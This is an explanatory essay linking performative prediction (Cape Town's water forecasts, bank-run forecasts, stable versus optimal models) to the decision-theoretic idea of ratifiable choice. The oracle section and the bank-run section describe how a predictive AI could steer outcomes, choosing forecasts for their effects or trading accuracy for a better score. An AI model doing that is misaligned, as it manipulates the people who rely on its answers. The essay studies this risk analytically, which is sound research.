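# Ratifiable choice and performatively stable AI predictors

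## Predictions and choices that change what they are about

A performative prediction is one that influences the event it is about. One example comes from Cape Town's drought of 2016 to 2018. On 18 January 2018 the mayor, Patricia de Lille, said that the city was "now very likely" to reach Day Zero on 21 April. On that day the dams would be down to 13.5 percent of capacity and officials would turn off most of the taps. Residents cut their water use, and in March the city announced that it had avoided Day Zero (Behavioral Scientist, *How Cape Town Used Behavioral Science to Beat Its Water Crisis*). Warner and Meissner (2021), in *Cape Town’s “Day Zero” water crisis*, describe Day Zero as a deliberate "self-denying prophecy", a forecast meant to prevent what it predicted.

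It is less clear how much of the saving the forecasts caused. Booysen, Visser and Burger (2018), in *Temporal case study of household behavioural response to Cape Town’s “Day Zero”*, followed 16 households with smart cold-water meters and tested for breaks in the trend of their water use at particular dates. Use fell by about 100 litres a day around 11 October 2017, amid intense media coverage of a disaster plan in which the city expected to run out of water by March. They found no significant break when the city tightened its formal restrictions. Reassuring forecasts seem to have had the opposite effect: use stopped falling after two politicians said in late October that the city would probably not run dry, and it rose slightly when the city postponed Day Zero to July. The sample was small, though, and the households were mostly rich and had chosen to have the meters. Brühl and Visser (2021),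 in *The Cape Town drought*, found the largest savings, 20.1 to 24.3 percent, when Day Zero looked unavoidable. By then the city was also cutting water pressure, rationing each person to 50 litres a day and raising tariffs steeply, so the forecast was probably one of several causes.

Suppose the city had wanted a forecast that would still be right after everyone had heard it. Engineers might have used a machine-learning model and refit it every week to what residents did after the last forecast. The model might eventually have reached a point where refitting no longer changed it. Machine-learning researchers call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it brought about would leave it unchanged. Decision theorists have a similar idea about choices. Making a choice can provide evidence about how good it is, and they call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best given that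 evidence. They have argued about ratifiability for decades, and much of that argument bears on whether anyone should want a stable predictor.

### The reaction function and its fixed points

Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for some event, and let the reaction function f(p) give the event's true probability once p is public. When a city in a drought forecasts whether its taps will run dry, f slopes downward because alarming forecasts make people save water. Suppose, for illustration, that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If the city announces p = 0, people keep watering their lawns and the chance of dry taps is 0.9. If it announces p = 1, the chance drops to 0.1.

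If the city tries to be accurate and announces 0.9, which was the correct figure before anyone heard it, the true chance falls to 0.18. If it then corrects the forecast to 0.18, people relax and the true chance rises to 0.756. Only 0.5 is correct after the city announces it, because f(0.5) = 0.5. A prediction with f(p) = p is called a fixed point, or a self-consistent prediction.

An accurate forecast can still lead to a worse outcome than a false one. At the fixed point, the city's probability of losing its water is 0.5, while the false forecast of 0.9 lowers it to 0.18. A mayor who cares more about the water than about her record as a forecaster will prefer the false forecast.

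Other reaction functions slope upward. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently for that reason, and so makes a click more likely. (Their example of a downward slope is a traffic service that reports an empty road, which drivers then switch to.) A very clear case of an upward slope occurred in October 2025. Gamblers had staked $84,000 on which words would come up in an earnings call of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, closed the call by reading out a list of them (Bloomberg, *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability*, 2025). Armstrong told listeners that he had been tracking the prediction market (quoted by Tangermann on the news site Futurism). When f slopes upward there can be several fixed points,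 and the forecaster then cannot choose which one to announce on accuracy alone.

### The dispute over public prediction

Economists and philosophers debated predictions that affect their own outcomes long before anyone trained a model. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a sufficiently authoritative forecast would change what businesses did and so invalidate itself. The philosopher Karl Popper raised a related doubt about social prediction in articles in the 1940s and a 1957 book. He called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it.

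Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. They agreed with Morgenstern that a public prediction alters the outcome, but asked whether some public prediction might equal the outcome it causes. They proved that one exists using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a closed ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem can apply to predicted probabilities because the interval from 0 to 1 is a one-dimensional closed ball.

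In one dimension, a drawing shows why a continuous f must have a fixed point. The graph of f lies in a square, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting true probability up the side. Announcement and truth agree on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal, and any point where it does is a fixed point.

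The argument correctly refutes the claim that public prediction is impossible in principle, but it is much less useful to a working forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding the self-consistent forecast requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that the right forecast changes with their degree of belief. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of an economy to show that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

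The proof also needs f to be continuous. Suppose residents save water only if the city announces a chance of 0.5 or more that the taps will run dry. The true chance is 0.1 if they save water and 0.9 if they don't. The graph of f then jumps over the diagonal, and no announcement is correct. The city could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.5. Its average announcement would be 0.495 and the taps would run dry half the time, so the forecasts would be nearly right on average, but each one would be off by at least 0.4.

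*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) builds on randomised forecasts of this sort. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can always find a randomised predictor whose forecasts match outcomes, both on average and under a chosen set of finer tests. The proof doesn't require f to be continuous or known in advance, which makes it a far more useful existence result than the pencil argument. But Perdomo also constructs cases in which such a predictor passes every test and explains none of the variation in outcomes, even though another predictor would have had much smaller errors by pushing people towards more predictable behaviour.

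### Scoring a forecast

Training a predictor, or paying a human one for accuracy, requires scoring forecasts against outcomes. A common choice is the Brier loss, (p − y)², where lower is better. Here p is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.8 raises the expected loss to 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, and reporting 0.6 also gives 0.22. Reporting the true probability always minimizes the expected loss, because a report of p when the true probability is q has an expected loss of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q. The second measures how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster can't change.

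A rule for scoring forecasts is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not strictly proper, such as one whose loss is the distance between the reported probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but only 0.3 from reporting 1.

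All of this assumes that the report p does not affect the event. If it does, the event's probability q becomes a function of the report, f(p). The term q(1 − q) in the expected loss, which the forecaster could not change before, becomes f(p)(1 − f(p)), which depends on the report. The forecaster can then lower the expected loss either by bringing p closer to f(p) or by choosing a p that moves f(p) closer to 0 or 1.

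### Oracles

That second way matters for a proposal in AI safety to build oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions and take no other action. Many researchers worry about systems that pursue goals in the world, because a capable one might reshape its surroundings in ways that nobody wanted. They hope that a system that only reports what it believes would never acquire a drive to do this. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, places "Scientist AI" in this tradition. Scientist AI is a research programme of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to build AI that explains and predicts but has no aims of its own.

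The difficulty is that people read the answers and act on them. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard she works. Suppose three answers, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, would each be accurate if announced, though 0.8 only precariously. Choosing one of them means making a decision about her company, and her question gives the oracle no basis for that decision.

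The Brier loss does not help much here. At a fixed point the first term vanishes and the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an answer of 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8, and 0.09 for 0.9. Ruining the company and making it succeed therefore have the same expected loss, and 0.8 has a higher one only because outcomes there are harder to predict.

Steering means selecting a prediction because of the outcome it brings about. An oracle could steer even if its only power over the world were its choice of answer. Heitzig worries that a capable system might use this freedom to favour outcomes it prefers, but does not regard the influence itself as a fault, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. If this is right, only making predictions is not enough to make a system safe, and one also has to ask how it chooses among self-consistent answers.

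### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have a standard puzzle about choices and predictions, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box holds 5 units of money. The opaque box holds 10 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take both. The predictor has already acted, and the agent knows all of this. (The usual telling, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, has a million dollars and a thousand; the smaller numbers make the arithmetic easier.)

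| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take two boxes | 15 | 5 |

Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about the state of the world. To evaluate an act, the agent works out the probability of each state given that she performs it, and weights the payoffs by those probabilities. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time whichever way she chooses, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 and taking two is worth 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, so she takes one box. With these payoffs, she would do so for any predictor who is right more than 75 percent of the time.

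In causal decision theory, the value of an act depends on what it causes. Her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so her credence that the box is full, c, is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth 10c and taking both is worth 10c + 5, so she takes both whatever c is.

Defenders of taking one box and causal decision theorists have not persuaded each other. The defenders mostly argue from results, since people who take one box leave richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that each person who took one box and found 10 in it could have had 15 by taking both. They can agree that it would be wise to become, ahead of time, someone who takes one box, but they insist that once the boxes are in place, the rational act is to take both.

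The same problem arises in more ordinary cases without a predictor. Two people who think alike are in separate rooms, and each must decide whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but each can treat her own cooperation as a sign that the other is cooperating too. She should therefore cooperate on the evidential view but defect on the causal view.

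De Lille's announcement caused people to save water, whereas taking one box doesn't affect what is in it. But in both cases, settling on an option changes what one should believe about the facts that make it good or bad. A causal decision theorist can ignore this in Newcomb's problem, because she prefers two boxes whatever the value of c. She can't ignore it when the payoffs make the better option depend on c. As she inclines towards an option, she learns something about what the predictor foresaw and her credence changes, so the option may stop looking best, just as the city's forecast of 0.9 stopped being true once the city had published it.

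## How the ratifiability test works

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a test on this observation. He developed evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and added the test in the second edition (1983). He proposed that an agent should judge each option by the beliefs she would have after settling on it. "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen," he wrote (quoted in Sobel 1986, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

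To test an option A, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. She supposes that she has finally decided on A.
2. She updates her beliefs about the world on that supposition.
3. With the updated beliefs, she works out how good it would be to perform A, and how good it would be to perform each alternative.
4. If no alternative comes out better than A, then A is ratifiable.

She tests every other option in the same way, starting again each time from the beliefs she has now.

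Sobel writes the test as a formula. Let A\* be the final decision to do A, and let u(B, S) be the value of doing B when the world is in state S. Given a decision to do A, the value of doing B is

V(B | A\*) = Σ P(S | B and A\*) × u(B, S),

where the sum runs over the possible states. A is ratifiable if V(A | A\*) ≥ V(B | A\*) for every alternative B.

### Deciding and performing

The formula treats deciding on A and doing A as two separate events, so an agent can decide on one thing and do another. The probability of a state given "B and A\*" is calculated by dividing by the probability of "B and A\*", so it is undefined if that probability is zero. Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, points out that Jeffrey therefore had to assume that an agent always has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of failing to carry out her decision. A stroke might stop a prisoner who had decided to confess,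 or someone might secretly give a truth drug to a prisoner who had decided not to. A change of mind doesn't count as such a failure, because the decision in the test is final.

These accidents matter only because they let an agent ask what taking both boxes would be worth to someone who had just decided to take one, and who therefore had good evidence that the opaque box was full. Jeffrey thought that a decision usually carries all the evidence that the act would carry. If so, once the agent has taken her decision into account, her act gives her no further evidence about what the predictor foresaw. Philosophers say that the decision "screens off" the act from the state. When it does, and the act can't affect the state either, P(S | B and A\*) equals P(S | A\*), and the agent uses the same probabilities to evaluate every alternative.

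### Newcomb's problem

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the payoffs are the same as before and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time. We assume that the decision screens off the act from the prediction, so once the decision is known, the act gives no further evidence about what was predicted.

| Supposed decision | Chance that the opaque box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking two boxes | Ratifiable? |
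| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | 0.9 | 9 | 14 | No |
| Take two boxes | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | Yes |

An agent who has decided to take one box thinks the opaque box is probably full. She expects 14 from taking both boxes and only 9 from taking one, so one-boxing fails the test. An agent who has decided to take both thinks the opaque box is probably empty, but she still expects 6 from taking both and only 1 from taking one, so two-boxing passes.

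Evidential decision theory compares the 9 in the top row with the 6 in the bottom row and recommends taking one box. Jeffrey's test compares values only within a row. Within a row, the agent's beliefs about the opaque box stay the same, so taking both boxes is always worth 5 more, the amount in the transparent box. People who take one box end up richer, but their choice fails the test because each of them believes, as she acts, that she could get more by taking both.

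### A coordination game

More than one option can pass. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, uses a game in which two players each choose a or b. If both choose a, each gets 2. If both choose b, each gets 1. If they choose differently, both get 0. The agent's opponent follows the same policy as the agent, including the same probabilities if the agent randomises. Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) has a version with a "nice demon" who predicts what the agent will do and arranges a reward for her if the prediction is right.

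Suppose she decides on a. She expects the other player to choose a, so a is worth 2 to her and b is worth nothing. Option a therefore passes. If she decides on b, she expects the other player to choose b. Now b is worth 1 and a is worth nothing, so b passes too, even though both players would be better off if they both chose a. The test gives this result because she holds the other player's choice fixed while she considers switching.

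She could also choose at random. If she picks a with probability q, so does the other player, and a is then worth 2q to her while b is worth 1 − q. The two are equal when q = 1/3, where each is worth 2/3. Given that mixture, she can't do better by switching to a, b or any other mixture, so it is also ratifiable. But it is the worst mixture she could have chosen, because when both players choose a with probability q, each gets 2q² + (1 − q)² on average, which is lowest at q = 1/3.

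Passing the test is therefore little evidence of how good an option is compared with others that pass. Game theorists see the same limitation in Nash equilibria, where no player would gain by being the only one to change. Bell and colleagues note that in a symmetric game against someone who follows the same policy, an option is ratifiable exactly when both players' choosing it is a Nash equilibrium.

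### Why Jeffrey wanted the test

Jeffrey wanted a theory of rational choice that did not use the notion of causation. In his 1965 theory, an agent needs only her desires and probabilities. Rabinowicz thinks Jeffrey assumed at the time that an act can't be evidence about a state if the agent is sure the act can't influence it. Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to that assumption, and it persuaded Jeffrey that his theory sometimes recommended the wrong act.

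Jeffrey could have gotten the verdicts he now wanted from causal decision theory, but only by bringing causation into his theory. Ratifiability seemed to give the same verdicts without it. As Huttegger (2023) recounts in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Jeffrey held that people act on the beliefs they have at the end of deliberation, not the start. If, by the time she acts, an agent already knows everything she could learn from her act, she has no reason to choose it for the good news it would bring. The drawback, as Sobel says, is that the theory has to treat decisions as distinct from acts and prior to them.

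One of Jeffrey's examples was a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Each prisoner's payoff is −1 if both stay silent and −4 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets 0 and the other gets −10. Under evidential decision theory, each should stay silent, which Jeffrey considered bad advice.

A prisoner who has decided to confess is nearly sure that the other will confess too. Confessing is then worth about −4 and silence about −10, so confessing passes his test. If she has decided to stay silent, she is nearly sure that the other will too. Silence is then worth about −1 and confessing about 0, so silence fails. The test recommends confessing, as causal decision theory does.

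### The difficulty that made Jeffrey retreat

All of this depends on the decision screening off the act. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which it doesn't. Suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out her decision would probably stop the other as well. If a prisoner has decided to confess but finds herself staying silent, she has evidence that the other is staying silent too. If she has decided to stay silent but finds herself confessing, she has evidence that the other is also confessing. So whichever she has decided, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about −4. Confessing therefore fails the test and silence passes, which is the result Jeffrey had designed the test to avoid.

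Sobel accepts that the case is possible but doubts that it is plausible. It is hard to think of an accident, such as a stroke, that would happen to one prisoner if and only if it happened to the other. He gives a more natural example, in which a man in a cinema would love some popcorn but plans to stay in his seat because he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The man also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if this signal influences him.

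If he supposes that he has decided to go, he becomes nearly sure that there is popcorn, so going looks best. If he supposes that he has decided to stay, he expects no popcorn. But if he then found himself walking to the lobby anyway, the most likely explanation would be that the signal had made him go, and so that there was popcorn. Going therefore looks better even when he supposes that he has decided to stay, which makes it the only ratifiable choice. Yet a man who is nearly sure that there is no popcorn should obviously stay.

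Jeffrey seems to have seen the problem just before the second edition went to press. In its preface, he claims to reach the right solutions in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, and Sobel suspects that he added the bracketed words at the last minute. According to Rabinowicz, Jeffrey explicitly limited the test to cases in which the decision screens off the act. In *Decision*, a later chapter that he put online, Jeffrey wrote that ratifiability had "proved to break down in certain cases".

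By then Jeffrey, who had set out to show that his theory could solve Newcomb's problem, no longer thought that the problem was a real decision. Its description gives both the probability of each state given each act and the probability of each act given each state. Together, these probabilities determine how likely the agent is to perform each act before she has deliberated. Jeffrey concluded that such an agent is finding out what she is already going to do, and compared the problem to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs forever and returns to where it began.

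### Causal versions of the test

Other philosophers kept the idea of ratifiability and gave up the aim of avoiding causation. In Skyrms's version, the states K are ones that the agent can't influence, and the value of doing B on the supposition that she does A is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K).

An option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B. Both sides use probabilities conditional on A, the option the agent supposes she will take. B affects the payoffs but gives her no further evidence, so she no longer needs to imagine deciding on A and accidentally doing B.

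Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives essentially the same definition and explains that it combines two kinds of hypothetical reasoning. When an agent supposes that she takes one box, she infers what the predictor must have foreseen. When she then asks what she would have got by taking both, she keeps the prediction fixed. Paul Weirich had also proposed in 1985 that agents should suppose that they perform the option, not merely that they decide to, since deciding and doing can differ in value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, driving through a flooded stretch of road may be worthwhile because it is the quickest route, but deciding to drive through it may not be, because the water might be deep enough to swamp the car.

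The causal versions handle van Fraassen's prisoners correctly. A prisoner who supposes that she confesses is nearly sure that the other does too, and remains so when she considers silence. Confessing is then worth about −4 and silence about −10, so confessing passes. Silence fails for the same reason as in the original dilemma. In the popcorn case, both options pass. If the man supposes that he stays, he expects no popcorn, and he still expects none when he considers going.

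But these versions don't give Jeffrey what he wanted, because an agent needs causal judgment to pick out the states that her acts can't influence. Skyrms observes that once she has done so, she can simply maximize causal expected utility. He thinks ratifiability is interesting mainly because it brings the idea of equilibrium into the theory of individual choice. The economist Robert Aumann had arrived at the same notion in 1987 while studying equilibria in games, apparently without knowing the philosophers' work. Rabinowicz later called it "stability".

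### How much the test should decide

Jeffrey originally proposed ratifiability as a complete rule, under which an option is worth choosing if and only if it is ratifiable. But in the coordination game this rule permits a, b and the worst possible mixture. In other problems, such as Death in Damascus, no option is ratifiable, so the rule gives no guidance. In that problem, a man must choose between two cities, and Death has probably predicted where he will be.

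Harper treats ratifiability as a necessary condition instead. If any option is ratifiable, the agent discards those that aren't and chooses among the rest by causal expected utility, using her current beliefs. This gives the right answer in the popcorn case. Both options are ratifiable, and since the man currently thinks there is no popcorn, he stays in his seat. If no option is ratifiable, Harper accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation.

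One could give ratifiability still less weight and use it only as a tie-breaker among options that already have the highest causal expected utility. The choice between these roles matters most when the option that looks best now isn't ratifiable, and Rabinowicz constructed a case of this kind. Two travellers who think very much alike want to meet, but they can't communicate or toss a coin. Each comes to a fork and must go left, straight on or right. They will meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The road straight ahead has a heavy toll, and the left road is more comfortable than the right. These are the payoffs for one of them:

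| | Other goes left | Other goes straight on | Other goes right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Go straight on | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the past, both travellers have usually gone left. Suppose she now thinks the other traveller has a 0.7 chance of going left, 0.1 of going straight on and 0.2 of going right. Going right is then worth 0.7 to her, going left 0.3 and going straight on −0.4, so causal decision theory recommends going right.

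But she also expects the other traveller to do as she does. Whichever road she decides on, she thinks he has a 0.9 chance of taking it and a 0.05 chance of taking each of the others. If she decides to go right, he will probably go right too, so she would do better to go left. Likewise, if she decides to go left, she would do better to go right. Only the toll road is ratifiable, because if she decides to take it, it is worth 0.4, while left is worth 0.15 and right 0.05. She takes the toll road under both Jeffrey's rule and Harper's. If ratifiability is used only to break ties, she goes right, because no roads are tied.

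Rabinowicz stipulates that the decision screens off the act here, so he can show that ratifiability sometimes conflicts with causal decision theory without relying on van Fraassen's difficulty. The disagreement is about which beliefs an agent should use. On the ordinary causal view, she should use her current ones. Harper replies that committing to an unratifiable option gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

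Skyrms proved a result that gives Harper some support. Suppose an agent knows that she will receive some information, update on it, and then choose an option with the highest expected utility. Suppose she also knows what she will choose for each thing she might learn, including how she will break ties. Then every option she thinks she might choose is ratifiable, because an option that is best given each of several pieces of information is also best given only that one of them is true. If she learns that she will choose A, she learns only that she has received one of the pieces of information that lead to A, so A must be best given that she chooses it.

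Rabinowicz's traveller lacks the self-knowledge that Skyrms's proof assumes. She thinks her companion will probably go left and will probably do as she does, so she must think she will probably go left too, although going left is not ratifiable. If she had that self-knowledge, she would be certain of taking the toll road and would expect to meet her companion there, and the rules would no longer conflict. The proof does not show that an agent without such self-knowledge ought to choose a ratifiable option, and real agents often lack it.

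### Strong and weak ratifiability

Bell and colleagues adapt the test to learning systems that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by a policy. They treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, given that the system follows it, every action with a positive probability is at least as good as every other available action. This is close to what philosophers mean by "ratifiable".

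A policy is weakly ratifiable if all the actions it uses do equally well, given that policy, even though actions it never uses might do much better. A policy that always takes the same action is therefore weakly ratifiable, because it has only one action to compare. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is weakly but not strongly ratifiable. Weak ratifiability is useful for describing a system that has stopped trying alternatives and so has no data that would reveal a better one.

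Even weak ratifiability can rule out the best policy. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a system chooses between two actions, and the environment penalises it for using one more than the other. If it takes the first action with probability x, the first action pays 1 − 100(x − 0.5)² and the second pays −100(x − 0.5)². The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5 on average. This policy isn't weakly ratifiable, because it uses both actions even though the first always pays 1 more than the second. If the system switched to always taking the first action, its payoff would fall to −24.

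## Stable predictions as ratifiable choices

Jeffrey's agent judges an option by the beliefs she would have after deciding on it. Engineers who retrain a model similarly judge it by data it helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones higher interest. The higher interest makes their loans harder to repay, so a prediction of default makes default more likely. If the bank replaces its model, both the interest rates and the defaults change.

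In ordinary machine learning, the data are the same whichever model the engineers choose. Here the data depend on the deployed model, so the engineers have to specify both the model they are scoring and the model that was in use when the data were collected. Let L(B | A) be the average loss of model B on the data that result from deploying model A. For the bank, this is how badly B would have predicted defaults among people paying the interest rates that A led to.

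Perdomo and colleagues use this quantity to define two standards for a model A:

- A is performatively stable if L(A | A) ≤ L(B | A) for every model B.
- A is performatively optimal if L(A | A) ≤ L(B | B) for every model B.

The left-hand sides are the same. To check stability, engineers score every rival on the data that A brought about, whereas to check optimality they would have to score each rival on the data that it would bring about itself. An optimal model therefore never has a higher loss on its own data than a stable model has on its own.

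Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe checking it by deploying the model, collecting data, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Optimality is harder to certify because the data from one deployment generally can't be used to tell how another model would do in use. They compare stable points to echo chambers. Nothing the bank observes contradicts its model, although some other model might have had a lower loss.

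In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, each case has a feature x equal to 1 or −1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and assigns an event a probability of 0.5 + θx. The true probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. Under squared loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

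If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25. For cases with x = 1, the model then predicts 0.75, which is correct. The optimal θ is 1/3, which gives a prediction of about 0.83 when the true probability is about 0.77. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but its loss is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because they make the events more predictable. When ε is 0, there is no feedback and the two models are the same.

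### The correspondence

The parallel with ratifiability goes line by line:

| Choosing an option | Retraining a model |
| --- | --- |
| The agent finally decides on A | The engineers deploy model A |
| Her beliefs about the world, given that decision | The data that A brings about |
| The value of an alternative B, by those beliefs | The loss of another model B on those data |
| A is ratifiable if no alternative does better | A is stable if no model has a lower loss |
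| Evidential decision theory values each option by the beliefs that go with that option | Performative optimality scores each model on the data that go with that model |

The formulas also match. Skyrms's version of the test compares the values U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K). Let the states K be the possible data, let P(K | A) be how often each occurs when A is deployed, and let u(B, K) be minus the loss of B on K. Then U(B | A) is −L(B | A), and the condition for A to be ratifiable becomes the condition for A to be stable.

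Skyrms also points out that the evidential value of option A is U(A | A). An agent who follows evidential decision theory therefore compares U(A | A) with U(B | B). Perdomo and colleagues define optimality by the same kind of comparison. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box, the evidential choice, was worth 9, and taking two, the ratifiable choice, was worth 6. Optimal models have the same kind of advantage over stable ones.

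### Why a stable prediction is correct

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that when the model is a single announced probability and the scoring rule is strictly proper, a prediction is stable exactly when it is a fixed point of the reaction function f.

The proof takes three steps:

1. If the forecaster announces p, the event's true probability is f(p).
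2. The prediction p is stable if no other report has a lower expected loss when the event's probability is f(p).
3. Under a strictly proper rule, only one report has the lowest expected loss, and that report is the true probability, f(p). So p is stable if and only if p = f(p).

The Brier loss shows this directly. If the forecaster announces a, a report of b has the expected loss

L(b | a) = (b − f(a))² + f(a)(1 − f(a)).

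Only the first term depends on b, and it is lowest when b = f(a), so the announced prediction a passes only if a = f(a).

The proof also works for events with more than two outcomes, and it does not require f to be continuous, though continuity matters for whether a fixed point exists. The stable predictions are the same under every strictly proper scoring rule.

### A forecast of a bank run

One of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. In a simple version, a forecast of p makes the true probability of a run f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the true probability, is 0.6.

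This table gives the Brier loss of three possible reports on the outcomes that each announcement brings about:

| Announced forecast | True probability of a run | Loss of 0.6 | Loss of 0.8 | Loss of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A forecast is stable if no other report in its row does better. In the top row, no report does better than 0.6, so 0.6 is stable. In the bottom row, the newspaper has announced that a run is certain, but a report of 0.8 would have done better on the same events, so a forecast of 1 is not stable.

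The optimal forecast has the lowest loss on the diagonal, where each forecast is evaluated against the outcomes it brings about. The losses there are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20. In general, announcing p has an expected loss of L(p | p), which for this f is 0.3 − 0.1p and is therefore lowest at p = 1. The optimal forecast is that a run is certain, even though a run then has a probability of 0.8. The newspaper gets a better score by making its forecast less accurate and a bank run more likely.

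Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such an improvement into two parts, which they call learning and steering. If the newspaper moves its forecast from 0.6 to 1, its loss on the existing outcomes rises from 0.24 to 0.40, so the change is worse in terms of learning. But the new forecast also changes what depositors do, and this steering effect lowers the loss to 0.20, which more than makes up for the lost accuracy.

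Myopic retraining moves the forecast in the opposite direction. If the newspaper starts at 1 and keeps refitting, it announces 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and each step halves the remaining distance to 0.6. Every refit looks like an improvement on the data at hand. When the forecast is 1, for instance, switching to 0.8 appears to cut the loss from 0.20 to 0.16. Once the newspaper announces 0.8, however, fewer depositors panic, the outcome becomes harder to call, and the loss is 0.22. It keeps rising towards 0.24. (With other reaction functions, retraining may never settle down.)

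Unlike the stable forecast, the optimal one depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Developers train language models on a loss that is the negative of this score. Under this rule, announcing 1 risks an infinitely bad score, and the optimal forecast is about 0.82. Announcing 0.82 makes the true probability of a run about 0.71. The stable forecast is still 0.6.

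According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, stable and optimal models can differ because machine learning does not assume that perfect prediction is possible. If the newspaper could predict perfectly, a self-consistent forecast would have no loss, so no other forecast could do better. Here the newspaper can report any probability, but whether a run happens still depends partly on chance. Even a self-consistent forecast therefore has some loss, which the newspaper can reduce only by influencing the depositors.

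### The oracle game

Oesterheld and colleagues link stable predictions to ratifiability through a two-player game they call the oracle game. Their paper draws on an earlier post by Treutlein and Hudson that described the game. One player, the predictor, chooses a report p. At the same time, the other player, which can be thought of as a model of the world, chooses a probability q for the event. The predictor's payoff is the expected score of reporting p when the event has probability q. The world model's payoff is highest when q = f(p), meaning that q correctly reflects the effect of the report.

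Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the predictor's best reply to q is to report p = q, and the world model's best reply to p is q = f(p). Both hold only if p = f(p), so the game's Nash equilibria are exactly the fixed points. In the bank-run example, p = 1 and q = 0.8 is not an equilibrium because the predictor would do better to report 0.8. If the players take turns replying to each other, they produce the same sequence of forecasts as the newspaper did when it retrained.

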